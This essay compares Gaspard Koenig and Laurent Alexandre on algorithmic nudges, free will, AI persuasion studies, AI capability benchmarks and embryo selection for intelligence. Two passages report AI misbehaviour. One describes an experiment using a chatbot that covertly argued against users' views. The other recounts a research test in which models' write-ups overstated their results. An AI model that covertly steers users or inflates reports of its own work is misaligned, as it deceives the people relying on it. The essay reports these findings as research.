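# Gaspard Koenig and Laurent Alexandre on AI, free will and human augmentation

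## Who are Koenig and Alexandre, and where have they disagreed?

Gaspard Koenig and Laurent Alexandre are French essayists who have spent years warning the French about artificial intelligence (AI). Koenig, a philosopher in the classical liberal tradition, argues in *La fin de l'individu* ("The end of the individual", 2019) that software that recommends and ranks is gradually taking over decisions people should make themselves. Alexandre, a surgeon who became an internet entrepreneur, argues in *La guerre des intelligences* ("The war of intelligences", 2017) that machines are overtaking human intelligence and that people, schools and Europe as a whole are doing far too little to keep up.

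### Two careers

Koenig, born in 1982, studied philosophy at the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective schools. According to the interview *Gaspard Koenig* (2016), he wrote speeches for Christine Lagarde when she was finance minister and advised the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in London on strategy. He then founded GenerationLibre, a think tank that promotes classical liberalism, in 2013. He has also published novels, written columns for *Les Echos* and the *Financial Times*, and taught philosophy at Sciences Po in Paris.

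A year before Koenig's book on AI came out, GenerationLibre's *Mes data sont à moi* (2018) called for data ownership, a legal property right that would let individuals withhold, license or sell their personal data. Koenig has recently turned to nature, which he examines as another challenge to liberal thought in *Nature et liberté en 2050* (2026).

Alexandre, born in 1960, trained as a urological surgeon but did not stay long in surgery, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*. He then studied at Sciences Po, the business school HEC and ENA, the school that trained France's senior civil servants. In 2000 he co-founded Doctissimo, a health website for the general public. The Lagardère group later bought it for 139 million euros, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014), and about half of the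 money went to Alexandre. In 2010 he bought DNAVision, a Belgian DNA-sequencing company, and much of what he writes about intelligence rests on genetics.

Alexandre made his name as a forecaster with *La mort de la mort* ("The death of death", 2011). More than a million people have watched a lecture in which he predicted lifespans of a thousand years. In April 2018 the geneticist Axel Kahn and 20 other researchers signed an article in *Le Monde* against his statements on how far intelligence is inherited, and Kahn called him a propagandist for transhumanism.

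Whether the label fits is disputed. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien described him in 2014 as close to the movement, but Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine vont tuer la mort* describes him as keeping his distance from transhumanist ideas and complaining about the "barbarians" of the new technologies. The two descriptions are compatible, because someone can predict that people will upgrade themselves, and even advise them to do so, without liking the companies that will sell the upgrades.

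### Nudges, free will, autonomy and transhumanism

A few terms carry most of the weight in both men's work.

A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that steers people towards one of them without forbidding the others. The ready-made replies in email programs are an example. Users can still write something else, but the suggested words are one tap away, and many people will use them. When Koenig asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, for an interview, the whole reply was "Sorry, I can't help you", and Koenig wondered whether Gmail had written it.

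*Free will* (in French, *libre arbitre*) is the power to choose for oneself. A court that fines a driver for running a red light assumes that the driver could have stopped. In liberal thought, responsibility, voting and the market also rest on the assumption that people have this power.

*Autonomy* means acting on one's own aims and judgments, not ones that someone else has instilled. One example is a habit Koenig described to the sociologist Ivan Napreenko in October 2023. Before he goes somewhere unfamiliar, he studies the route on Google Maps, tries to memorise it, and then does without geolocation. A walker who follows her phone's directions at every corner still has the power to choose, because she could ignore them whenever she liked, but she no longer judges for herself which way to go.

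In that interview, which Napreenko published in *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia* on the news site ForkLog, Koenig treated free will, independence and autonomy as the same thing. This is harmless in conversation but can do a lot of harm in an argument, because evidence that people follow recommendations bears on their autonomy and shows very little about whether they could have refused.

*Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to take human abilities beyond their present biological limits. An implant that let a healthy person see in the dark would do this, while reading glasses only bring weak eyes back to normal. The implant would be an example of *human augmentation*, which means raising the abilities of healthy people, as opposed to treating illness, by genetic, surgical, electronic or educational means. Alexandre's interest in augmentation started with schools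 as much as with implants.

### Koenig's journey and Harari's challenge

*La fin de l'individu* is a travel book. Over several months, Koenig met 125 specialists, including researchers, investors, legislators and artists. He travelled westwards round the world, from Cambridge and Oxford through the big American cities to Shanghai and Beijing, then home via Tel Aviv and Copenhagen. In the 2021 German edition, *Das Ende des Individuums*, Koenig admits that his diary was often half empty when he landed in a city and filled up as he went along.

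His hosts included Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, and John Gaughan, a Los Angeles illusionist. Gaughan had spent decades rebuilding the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a human player hidden inside. He told Koenig that AI belonged to the illusionist's trade, and Koenig came to agree. Machine learning, as he describes it, reproduces the results of human thought but not the process, and it depends on much unseen human labour. His standard example is a program that learns to recognise cats from huge numbers of photographs that people have labelled. This describes the technology as it stood in 2019.

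Koenig's book draws on 125 interviews, but it is not a survey. *Vive l'arbitre libre*, a review in Le Quotidien du Médecin, calls it slightly annoying that Koenig presents himself as a philosopher, and places the book in the tradition of the French essay. That seems fair. The interviews give Koenig examples and people to argue with, but his thesis depends on an argument he had found in another book before he set out.

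That other book is *Homo deus*, by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. In Koenig's retelling, Harari argues roughly that Western societies since the Enlightenment have treated the individual as the free author of his or her choices. This is why the customer is always right, why every adult has a vote, and why courts may punish. The sciences have already undermined free will in theory, and AI will now destroy it in practice by surrounding people with useful devices that take no account of it. If an algorithm knows me better than I know myself and proposes better decisions than I could reach alone, why do I still need a vote, and why should I answer for my crimes? Harari concludes that democracy, the free market and human rights cannot survive this.

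The claim that science has refuted free will is metaphysical, and if it is true, it was true long before anyone built a computer. The claim about AI is a prediction that people will hand over their decisions because doing so is comfortable and works well. A person could reject the metaphysical claim and still find the prediction alarming.

Koenig is mostly alarmed by the prediction. He thinks liberals can no longer rely on their usual reply to such worries, that nobody forces anyone to click, because an act can be voluntary, meaning uncoerced, and perhaps still not be free. He compares the situation to the crash of 1929, after which liberals had to give up pure *laissez-faire* and accept some state regulation. He thinks AI should likewise make them re-examine their faith in individual rationality.

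Koenig eventually took the matter to Harari himself, in Tel Aviv. In the book, he defends what he calls *arbitre libre*. The phrase reverses *libre arbitre*, the French term for free will, and means a person's own process of deliberation. This is a shrewd choice, because we don't have to settle whether the will is free to notice that someone has skipped deliberating.

### Alexandre's book, before and after ChatGPT

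Alexandre's book *La guerre des intelligences* exists in two quite different versions. In the first, which runs to 339 pages, Alexandre (2017) promised in his subtitle to explain how AI would revolutionise education. A paperback followed in 2019. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alexandre (2023) published a 473-page version with the new subtitle "in the age of ChatGPT". Library cataloguers classed the first version under education and the 2023 version under artificial intelligence.

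The emphasis had also shifted. The summary of the 2023 edition opens with ChatGPT gaining 200 million users within weeks. It then turns to OpenAI head Sam Altman's wish to build a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. According to the summary, schools and workplaces will need to be completely rebuilt, and the country's leaders have not grasped what is coming. Alexandre has since extended this theme to university courses, which he attacks in a later book with Olivier Babeau. 21News' *Laurent Alexandre* reports that he recommends self-teaching and very short courses instead.

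In 2017, Alexandre's main subject was already intelligence and how much of it different people have. In his review *La Guerre des Intelligences* (2018), the neuroradiologist Luc Picard quotes Alexandre's view that intelligence is the mother of all inequalities. He also reports Alexandre's forecast that the quarrel between left and right will give way to one between transhumanists and "bioconservatives", who want to leave human biology as it is. Picard found the book stimulating but thought some of its predictions were probably exaggerated, such as the disappearance of orthodontists by 2030. Agence Europe's reviewer, in *La guerre des intelligences*, also recommended the book but complained that Alexandre's personal beliefs run all through it.

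Alexandre also draws on Harari, but for a different purpose than Koenig, who reads him as a prophet of the end of the liberal citizen. Alexandre takes from Harari's earlier book *Sapiens* the reminder that our ancestors eliminated the Neanderthals, who had a culture of their own, and he treats this as a precedent in which the cleverer species wins.

Alexandre also cares about autonomy. He ends the 2017 book with a letter to his children, telling them to be as free as they can, to fight their genetic and neurobiological determinisms, and to be autonomous. Koenig also uses the word "autonomy" for what he wants to protect, but he thinks the threat to it comes through the phone, whereas Alexandre, at least in this letter, locates it in genes and neurons.

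### Have they ever debated each other?

Web searches turn up no debate or joint interview between the two men, and no column in which one answers the other. Such an exchange may still have taken place, since both have been newspaper columnists, and French radio and television archives contain a lot of material that doesn't appear in web searches.

The evidence that can be checked in their texts supports this. Alexandre's first edition came out two years before *La fin de l'individu*, so it cannot be a reply to that book. Koenig's introduction discusses Harari, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel but does not name Alexandre. The long 2023 conversation with Napreenko does not name him either, although it covers superintelligence, jobs and European regulation, all subjects on which Alexandre had published by then.

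Each of them has certainly debated other people:

- On 25 January 2018 the magazine *Le Point* printed an exchange between Koenig and Laurent Solly, Facebook's director for France and southern Europe. In Durand-Parenti, Grallet and Parrino (2018), in *Kœnig-Solly : à qui appartiennent nos data ?*, Koenig's position is that people can protect their data only by owning them. Asked whether one could use Facebook without giving any data, Solly replied that sharing information is the reason Facebook exists.
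- In June 2018 Alexandre faced the biologist Jacques Testart, a pioneer of in vitro fertilisation in France. According to Genethique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018), Testart called transhumanism "an infantile ideology" and another word for eugenics. Alexandre did not deny the link with eugenics, and said that in vitro fertilisation can serve either medicine or augmentation.
- In February 2025 the Patriots for Europe Foundation (2025), which has ties to the group of that name in the European Parliament, published a talk by Alexandre on ChatGPT together with his debate with the philosopher Olivier Rey on what AI means for civilisation.
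- On 25 May 2025 Koenig was on the programme of a panel in Paris on whether AI can help us govern, which IRCAM (2025), a music research institute, included in its festival. Alexandre was not among the speakers.

The disagreement between Koenig and Alexandre therefore has to be found mainly by comparing separate texts. When Koenig seems to be answering Alexandre, he is usually answering Harari or Silicon Valley, and Alexandre aims his remarks about bioconservatives at a group, not at Koenig personally. Koenig fits poorly in that group. He told Napreenko that he considers technology neutral and that he happily uses AI to identify plants from their leaves. He objects to the steering of people's choices, and someone could share that objection without opposing changes to human biology.

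Koenig and Alexandre differ on three questions. The first is whether people who let algorithms guide them still choose freely. Koenig thinks such guidance gradually erodes freedom, while Alexandre is more worried about technologies that could alter memories and convictions directly in the brain. The second is whether people need augmentation to keep up with AI. Alexandre thinks they do, while Koenig, who regards superintelligence as a myth, has much less reason to think so. The third is what Europe should do. In *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*, published in Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Alexandre warns that the continent is letting itself fall behind, to the detriment of future generations. Koenig would accept a less efficient economy in exchange for more personal freedom. They come closest to direct disagreement on this question because, from Alexandre's point of view,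 the limits Koenig favors look like the habit that put Europe behind.

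## Does guidance by algorithms take away a person's freedom to choose?

Koenig thinks guidance by algorithms can take away a person's freedom to choose, even without coercion. His argument starts with what software can predict and ends with conclusions about voting and criminal law. A reader may well accept the early steps without accepting the later ones.

### From prediction to abdication

In one of Facebook's European laboratories, Koenig watched a researcher who wanted a program to use a single picture of a street to predict what would happen next, such as whether a car would pull out or a child would drop a ball. Koenig writes that he stepped back, perhaps for fear that a line describing his own behaviour would appear on the screen.

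A customer is no less free because his baker can predict exactly what he will order. But prediction can reduce freedom when a system uses it to arrange the options, for example by automatically starting a film the viewer will probably like. The film is usually good enough, so she watches it, and after enough evenings like this she no longer asks herself what she would like to see. Koenig, spelling out Harari's prophecy, describes the end of this process as a triumph of convenience, in which people give up the freedom to choose, to rebel and to be wrong.

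The last step of the argument is political, and Koenig takes it from Harari. If people no longer make their own choices, there is little reason to defer to customers, count votes or punish defendants. *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu*, a review from the IRDT, a research institute at the University of Trier, lists the consequences Koenig expects. He foresees an economy without a market, because an algorithm allocates resources, and law without culprits, because automatic enforcement no longer depends on people respecting the law. For example, the driver of a car that cannot exceed the speed limit would have no choice about whether to obey it.

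The argument is weakest where it moves from the viewer on her sofa to the defendant in court. People have always let parents, priests and newspapers shape their choices, and courts have punished them all the same. A man who follows bad advice is still responsible for following it. Koenig's conclusion holds only if algorithms guide almost every decision, which is presumably why he titles one part of his book "The universal nudge". That algorithms will spread this far is a forecast, and the viewer's habits don't establish it.

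### Why an unforced act may not be free

The usual liberal test of freedom is whether someone was forced, so the viewer is free because she could have pressed stop. Koenig objects that this test covers only the moment of choosing, not how she came to have those options and want them.

Koenig's *arbitre libre*, a person's own process of deliberation, is meant to fill that gap. The viewer could choose throughout, but she never did. Le Quotidien du Médecin's review of the book describes a society in which the comfort of recommendations has eliminated deliberation, and it presents Koenig as defending a right to wander, to live on the margins and to dissent. A good recommender tends to remove these things because it works from what people like the viewer have already enjoyed.

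The same review mentions an awkward case, Harari's belief that AI would have let him discover his homosexuality sooner and spared him much torment. The reviewer answers that algorithms eliminate chance, which people need to avoid repeating themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't really address the example. A young man who learns something true about himself has more to consider, and he still decides what to do about it. Whether a prediction harms *arbitre libre* seems to depend on whether it prompts a person to think or lets him avoid thinking.

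### The ladder

Koenig also asks who benefits from the convenient option. In his interview with Napreenko, he imagined a ladder with ten rungs and five people standing on the fifth. They decide that four of them can move up to the seventh rung while one drops to the third. The average height rises from 5 to 6.2, but one person is two rungs worse off. Koenig says this is a good decision from AI's standpoint.

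Utilitarian reasoning means judging a decision by its overall benefit to everyone affected. Koenig says that navigation apps apply it to traffic, so the route a driver gets may not be the best one for him. Suppose five drivers would each need 30 minutes on a crowded motorway. If an app sends one of them along a back road that takes 40 minutes, and the other four then need only 25, the average falls to 28 minutes. The driver on the back road loses ten minutes and probably doesn't know it.

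Koenig gives no evidence that commercial apps route people this way, and his criticism would not apply to an app that offered each driver his own fastest route. His two examples also differ, because the people on the ladder make the decision themselves, while the driver has no say. If the person who drops from the ladder has agreed to it, a liberal has much less to object to.

The ladder doesn't need AI either. A town council that closes a street to through traffic makes the same trade. IRDT's reviewer calls the book the most stimulating he has read on the subject, but suspects that Koenig's real quarrel is with utilitarianism. He grants that many AI applications rest on it, but says AI could equally serve a dictator or, he hopes, a free person.

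Koenig's best anecdote supports the reviewer. He bought a projector to watch films of his choice and found that it worked only with Netflix, Google Play and YouTube. He had to sign in to Gmail, and the system then identified him and began pushing content at him. He felt under assault. The arrangement served the companies and didn't move anyone's average up a rung. Koenig's complaint is about fairness in the case of the ladder and commercial pressure in the case of the projector, but an app could avoid both problems and still leave its user with nothing to decide.

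### Koenig's remedies

Koenig calls his personal answer "2.0 Stoicism" and takes it partly from Montaigne. Montaigne noticed in himself the greed for news that makes people break off a conversation to open a letter, and he used discipline to resist it. Koenig has turned off all notifications on his phone, and he switches the phone off in the mornings while he writes. He also recommends searching anonymously, so that earlier queries do not shape the results.

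Koenig is not proposing to give up the technology, which he considers neutral. He rejects the view, which he attributes to both Elon Musk and the French critic of technology Jacques Ellul, that technology has a politics of its own. He cites *The Dawn of Everything*, in which David Graeber and David Wengrow describe how some early communities settled down once they had farming tools while others stayed nomadic, so societies decided what to do with the tools. In the same way, Koenig says, particular commercial uses of AI carry an ideology, but the technology itself does not.

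Koenig's claim that technology is neutral is plausible for machine learning in general, but much less so for his projector. Its remote control had dedicated buttons for the big services. Someone designed the steering into the device, and buyers had to go through Google to see a film, whatever their values. Koenig could reply that this is what he means by a commercial use. That reply would protect his claim, but a buyer could then learn very little from it about any product in a shop.

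### Help that a person would endorse

The remedies suggest that Koenig doesn't object to all help. He asks an app to name a plant from its leaf, and nobody would say he has lost his autonomy. So a natural test is whether the person would endorse the help on reflection. Someone who sets up a monthly transfer into savings has chosen to stop deliberating about it, and she still acts on her own aims each time the money moves. Without some delegation, people would have no attention left for the decisions that matter. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma in which people lose their agency if they face too many complex decisions, but risk their autonomy if they let AI systems arrange their choices.

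The test handles many cases well, but it has two problems. First, it is easy to claim on someone else's behalf that she would endorse the guidance. The saver gave an instruction, whereas the video company is guessing what the viewer would endorse, and it profits from the guess. Second, the guidance may shape the person's reflection. A viewer who for ten years has seen only what the system offered may sincerely approve of it because she has little to compare it with. Endorsement counts for more when the person gave it beforehand, knows how the system works and can still manage without it.

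According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, telling people about a nudge does not change how susceptible they are to it. Their susceptibility depends on whether they already wanted the option. This is reassuring, since it suggests that nudges mostly help people towards their own aims. Chatbots that argue a case seem to be different. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card, shown before the chat, that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions on one of 60 British policy issues. The disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive, so at least part of its influence depended on people not knowing its purpose.

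### How well do nudges work?

Koenig's universal nudge looks less frightening if nudges barely change behaviour. In 2022 the psychologist Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* reports that it covered more than 200 studies with over 440 measured effects. The average effect was d = 0.43, which means that nudged and un-nudged people differed on average by 0.43 standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people vary. If the data follow a bell curve, the average nudged person scores higher than about 67% of un-nudged people, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

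But journals prefer striking results, so studies of unsuccessful nudges tend to go unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how much is missing. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study. On the bell curve, that is about 52% or 54%.

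| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure of the options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of the reanalysis slightly overstates its results. With the most precise estimates, the data favour some overall effect by about three to one, which Maier and colleagues count as weak evidence. They also found that results varied a great deal, so some nudges may work even if the average one does not. The evidence against information nudges is strong, but the evidence on nudges that change the structure of the options is inconclusive. This second type matters most for Koenig, because recommending and ranking are ways of structuring options.

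Other evidence suggests that nudges have small effects in practice. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also disputed the original reading of the data. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* cites a comparison in which nudges had an average impact of 8.7% in studies published in academic journals but only 1.4% in real-world trials run by "nudge units", organisations that apply nudges professionally.

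These findings should lower confidence that a clever layout can make people do almost anything. They apply less well to the systems Koenig has in mind, because a canteen lays out its food once for everybody, whereas a video app can rearrange its screen for each viewer and keep whatever works. A more basic problem is that the studies measure whether people chose differently, not whether they thought about their choice. If a viewer picks a film without thinking but would have picked the same one after careful thought, the measured effect on her is zero.

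### What the chatbot experiments measure

Chatbots that argue are newer than Koenig's book. They are much better at changing minds than most nudges are at changing behaviour, and they have mostly done so openly.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

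This result counts against the theory that hidden steering is the most powerful kind. But it is limited, because the covert chatbot could argue only when its user raised the topic, and many people can go for weeks without discussing economic policy. A feed that chooses what someone sees every day can show them the topic without being asked.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared open persuasion by AI and by skilled humans in almost 19,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a separate experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus.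 AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Five to ten months later, the AI's 12.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.9 points, though the humans' effect had vanished. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion on this scale has not shown up outside studies.

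A changed opinion does not by itself mean that someone has lost the freedom to choose. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A voter who reads 37 claims, weighs them and changes her mind has deliberated, possibly for the first time on that subject. In the experiments, a large effect would be measured for her, and none for a voter who keeps his opinion because he never thinks about politics.

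Some of the findings bear more directly on deliberation, and they are less comforting. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the share of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). People could inspect the reasons they were given, but not well. Koenig told Napreenko about a small case of his own, in which ChatGPT gave him a perfect remark on compost that it attributed to Rousseau. He discovered that it wasn't in *Emile* only by reading a whole volume, which few people would do.

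Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies of how people behave during the conversation. Participants debated matters such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, although a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI saw little point in arguing with something they couldn't convince, so they argued back less and were persuaded more as a result. This looks like the missing deliberation Koenig worries about, though some arguing back is only pride, and people who drop it may be listening better.

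Perhaps the best support for Koenig comes from a study of spending advice. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes to talk with an AI assistant about inflation and their money. The assistant generally recommended cutting back. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of the economics stayed largely the same. However, most of them had asked about their own household budgets, and people also follow a doctor's advice about their own health without learning much medicine.

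To test Koenig's claim properly, researchers would have to take the recommendations away after a year or two of use and see whether people could still choose and give reasons for their choices. Short experiments on opinions can't show this.

### Alexandre on manipulated voters

On this question, Alexandre is closer to Koenig than their reputations suggest. In the spring of 2019, the year Koenig's book came out, Alexandre called AI a cluster bomb for liberal democracy in *Le capitalisme cognitif et l'agression de la démocratie* (2019). He wrote that it permits radically new ways of manipulating voters and lets the digital giants, their clients and the intelligence services understand, influence and manipulate our brains. He concluded, as Koenig could have, that this calls free will, freedom, autonomy and identity into question.

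Alexandre's article offers no evidence for its assertions. The covert-chatbot result counts against the claim that voters are manipulated at least as much as it counts against Koenig. Alexandre blames powerful organisations, which he describes as taking hold of people's minds, and speaks of an "invisible coup d'état" by the owners of the technology. Koenig's viewer, by contrast, gives up her judgment because it is comfortable to do so.

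Koenig and Alexandre also agree that the damage will be unequal. Koenig told Napreenko that an educated elite will always exist, but that technology widens the gap between those who study and those whom algorithms manipulate from childhood. Alexandre wrote that AI gives an immense advantage to people with strong conceptual intelligence. He puts his hope in leaders who understand the technology. He has little faith in today's schools because, he claims, education has never been shown to raise intellectual ability. He wants governments to spend as much on research into teaching as on fighting cancer.

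## Do people need to be augmented to keep up with AI?

Alexandre's low opinion of schools is one step in a longer argument, which he has spread over two editions of *La guerre des intelligences* and many interviews. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI is overtaking human intelligence and making intelligence cheap.
2. People who cannot complement AI will lose work and standing.
3. Schooling as it exists cannot close the gap between them and everyone else.
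4. Society must therefore raise people's abilities, first with new teaching methods and then by genetic or electronic means.

### The argument in Alexandre's words

Alexandre made the economic argument most plainly in an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique*, soon after the 2017 edition of his book came out. He said that AI will be cheap and human intelligence is expensive, so the least gifted and least innovative people risk being left behind. In the same interview he dismissed the idea that automation would end work, because there are plenty of new jobs to invent. His concern is who will get them. According to Luc Picard's review of the 2017 edition, *La Guerre des Intelligences*, he would like to measure people by a "quotient of complementarity with AI".

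One alternative to augmentation is to divide the labour, with machines handling data and people handling care. The economist David Ricardo argued in 1817 that countries gain by concentrating on what they do relatively best, and many people now apply the same logic to humans and AI. Alexandre thinks this would be suicidal, and compares it to a defence industry making firecrackers in the age of the atom bomb. He argues that if humanity only comforted sick children, it would have no control over the technology.

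By June 2023, Alexandre doubted that people would keep even caring work. In a talk printed in the Patriots for Europe Foundation's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025), he cited a study in which a chatbot showed patients twice as much empathy as doctors did. The Belgian business professor Nicolas Neysen, in *Les hallucinations d'un transhumaniste*, objected that the chatbot had written 168 to 245 words per answer and the doctors 17 to 62. The study also involved no face-to-face consultations, where a doctor's gaze matters a lot.

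Picard quotes Alexandre as calling schools an obsolete technology because "everything happens before birth". Alexandre attributes at least half of intelligence to DNA, but some of his own evidence counts against him. He writes that the average French IQ fell by four points between 1990 and 2009, too short a time for the nation's genes to change much. He also writes that latrines raise a population's IQ as surely as schooling does, because they curb diseases that harm children's brains. Both latrines and schooling are environmental influences. "Half" describes how far genes account for differences between people in present conditions, and it doesn't limit how much better conditions could raise intelligence.

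In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by roughly one to five points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is determined entirely before birth. It doesn't refute Alexandre's point about the gaps between people, though, because schooling can raise everyone's IQ without narrowing those gaps.

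Alexandre wrote in an opinion piece, published in English by Worldcrunch, that people will have "no choice" but to raise their brain capacity radically. He wants universal brain development instead of a universal income. When critics object that there is more to being human than intelligence, he accuses them of class selfishness because they already have plenty of intelligence themselves.

Alexandre is less consistent about the means of augmentation. In Technologist's *We'll be thankful for all the progress in healthcare*, he says that if he had to choose, he would prefer embryo selection to brain implants, though he finds neither of the futures under discussion attractive. Agence Europe's reviewer saw the same preference in the 2023 edition. Yet the printed version of the June 2023 talk describes augmentation by implants or "intellectual eugenics" as not a viable solution for humanity, a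 few pages after Alexandre says that superintelligence would justify implants. He may be forecasting in one place and recommending in the other, but he leaves readers to work out which.

### Results without the process

Alexandre often measures AI in IQ points. In June 2023 he put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at 155, above 99.989% of the French, and said that only 20,000 of them surpassed it. Those figures are inconsistent, since 0.011% of France's 68 million people is about 7,500. He also said GPT-4 was gaining three points a month. By January 2025, according to *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, he was citing a gain of one point every four and a half days and predicting that human intelligence would be a thousandth of AI's within a decade.

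IQ is a poor measure for comparing people with AI. The scale ranks people against one another and has no zero, so "a thousandth" of someone's intelligence has no meaning on it. We can also infer something about a person's other abilities from her score on a few puzzles, because people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. That inference is less safe for a machine, which can solve the puzzles and still fail at other tasks.

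Koenig's more basic objection is that machines copy the results of thought without its process. Yann LeCun told him that "neural networks" are a metaphor, much as an aeroplane's wings are a metaphor for a bird's. In Koenig's standard example, a child who has seen one cat can recognise the next, but a program cannot. He applies this objection to 2018 newspaper reports that an AI had beaten 15 leading Chinese doctors at diagnosing brain tumours. He points out that thousands of doctors had labelled the images the AI learned from, and says it is no miracle that together they did better than 15 of their colleagues.

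That is a good description of the tumour program. But the aeroplane is an awkward example for Koenig, since it doesn't flap its wings and still flies faster than any bird. A machine that works differently from a brain may do worse, as well or better, and we can only find out which by checking its results.

In November 2026 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, even when no outside force acts on the fluid. Terence Tao (November 2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, reports that the two mathematicians and Matei Coiculescu did the same for the related Euler equations, and that both proofs have versions a computer can check. Koenig's account of the tumour program doesn't explain these results,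 because nobody had a stock of such proofs to label. The AI had learned from human mathematics and worked with human mathematicians, but doctoral students do this too.

Ordinary paid work is a better guide to people's jobs. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Professionals still did better on most projects, but such a rise in about a year fits Alexandre's forecast much better than Koenig's 2023 claim to Napreenko that only jobs that are already automated will disappear.

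AI models have done less well at original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

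Alexandre was right that AI would reach expert level in a lot of intellectual work, though it has not surpassed people at everything. His more modest claim, that AI already beats experts at several tasks, especially coding, is hard to dispute. He made it at a French National Assembly hearing in April 2026, according to a summary by Mind Map IA.

Koenig's distinction hardly matters to an employer once the results match. It matters more where nobody can easily check the result. A verified proof is correct however its author arrived at it, but a new research idea comes with its author's judgement of it, and in Epoch AI's test that judgement was unreliable. The distinction also matters to anyone who values doing the thinking, which is where Koenig locates autonomy. He reminded Napreenko that chess is more popular than ever, even though machines have beaten people at it for decades. That is somewhat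 reassuring, but very few chess players live on their winnings.

### Choosing among ten embryos

Alexandre thinks people must become cleverer, and he seems to prefer embryo selection as the means. Parents can already buy it. A couple goes through in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory combines thousands of small genetic differences into a score for each embryo, and the couple picks the one with the best score. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Genius children* (2025), parents in Silicon Valley are paying up to $50,000 for genetic testing that includes promises to screen for IQ.

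Some of the demand comes from people who share Alexandre's fear of AI. The journalist Zusha Elinson describes a mathematician who spent seven years looking for ways to stop advanced AI from destroying humanity. He concluded that nobody could stop it soon, and now promotes technology for making smarter humans. Vesoulis (2026) reports in *Unnatural Selection* that technology investors are funding embryo companies for similar reasons.

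A short formula gives the expected benefit:

expected gain ≈ E(n) × r × σ/√2

Here E(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54. The correlation between the genetic score and IQ is r. If the score explains 5% of the variance in IQ between people, r² is 0.05 and r is about 0.22. The standard deviation of IQ, σ, is 15 points. The √2 is there because the embryos are siblings, whose scores have half the variance of strangers' scores.

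The gain is then 1.54 × 0.22 × 10.6, or about 3.6 IQ points over a randomly chosen embryo. Additional embryos help very little. A hundred, far more than a couple can expect, would give about six points.

Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that selecting embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. They warned that the outcome for any one child varies widely. In most of the large families they studied with grown-up children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

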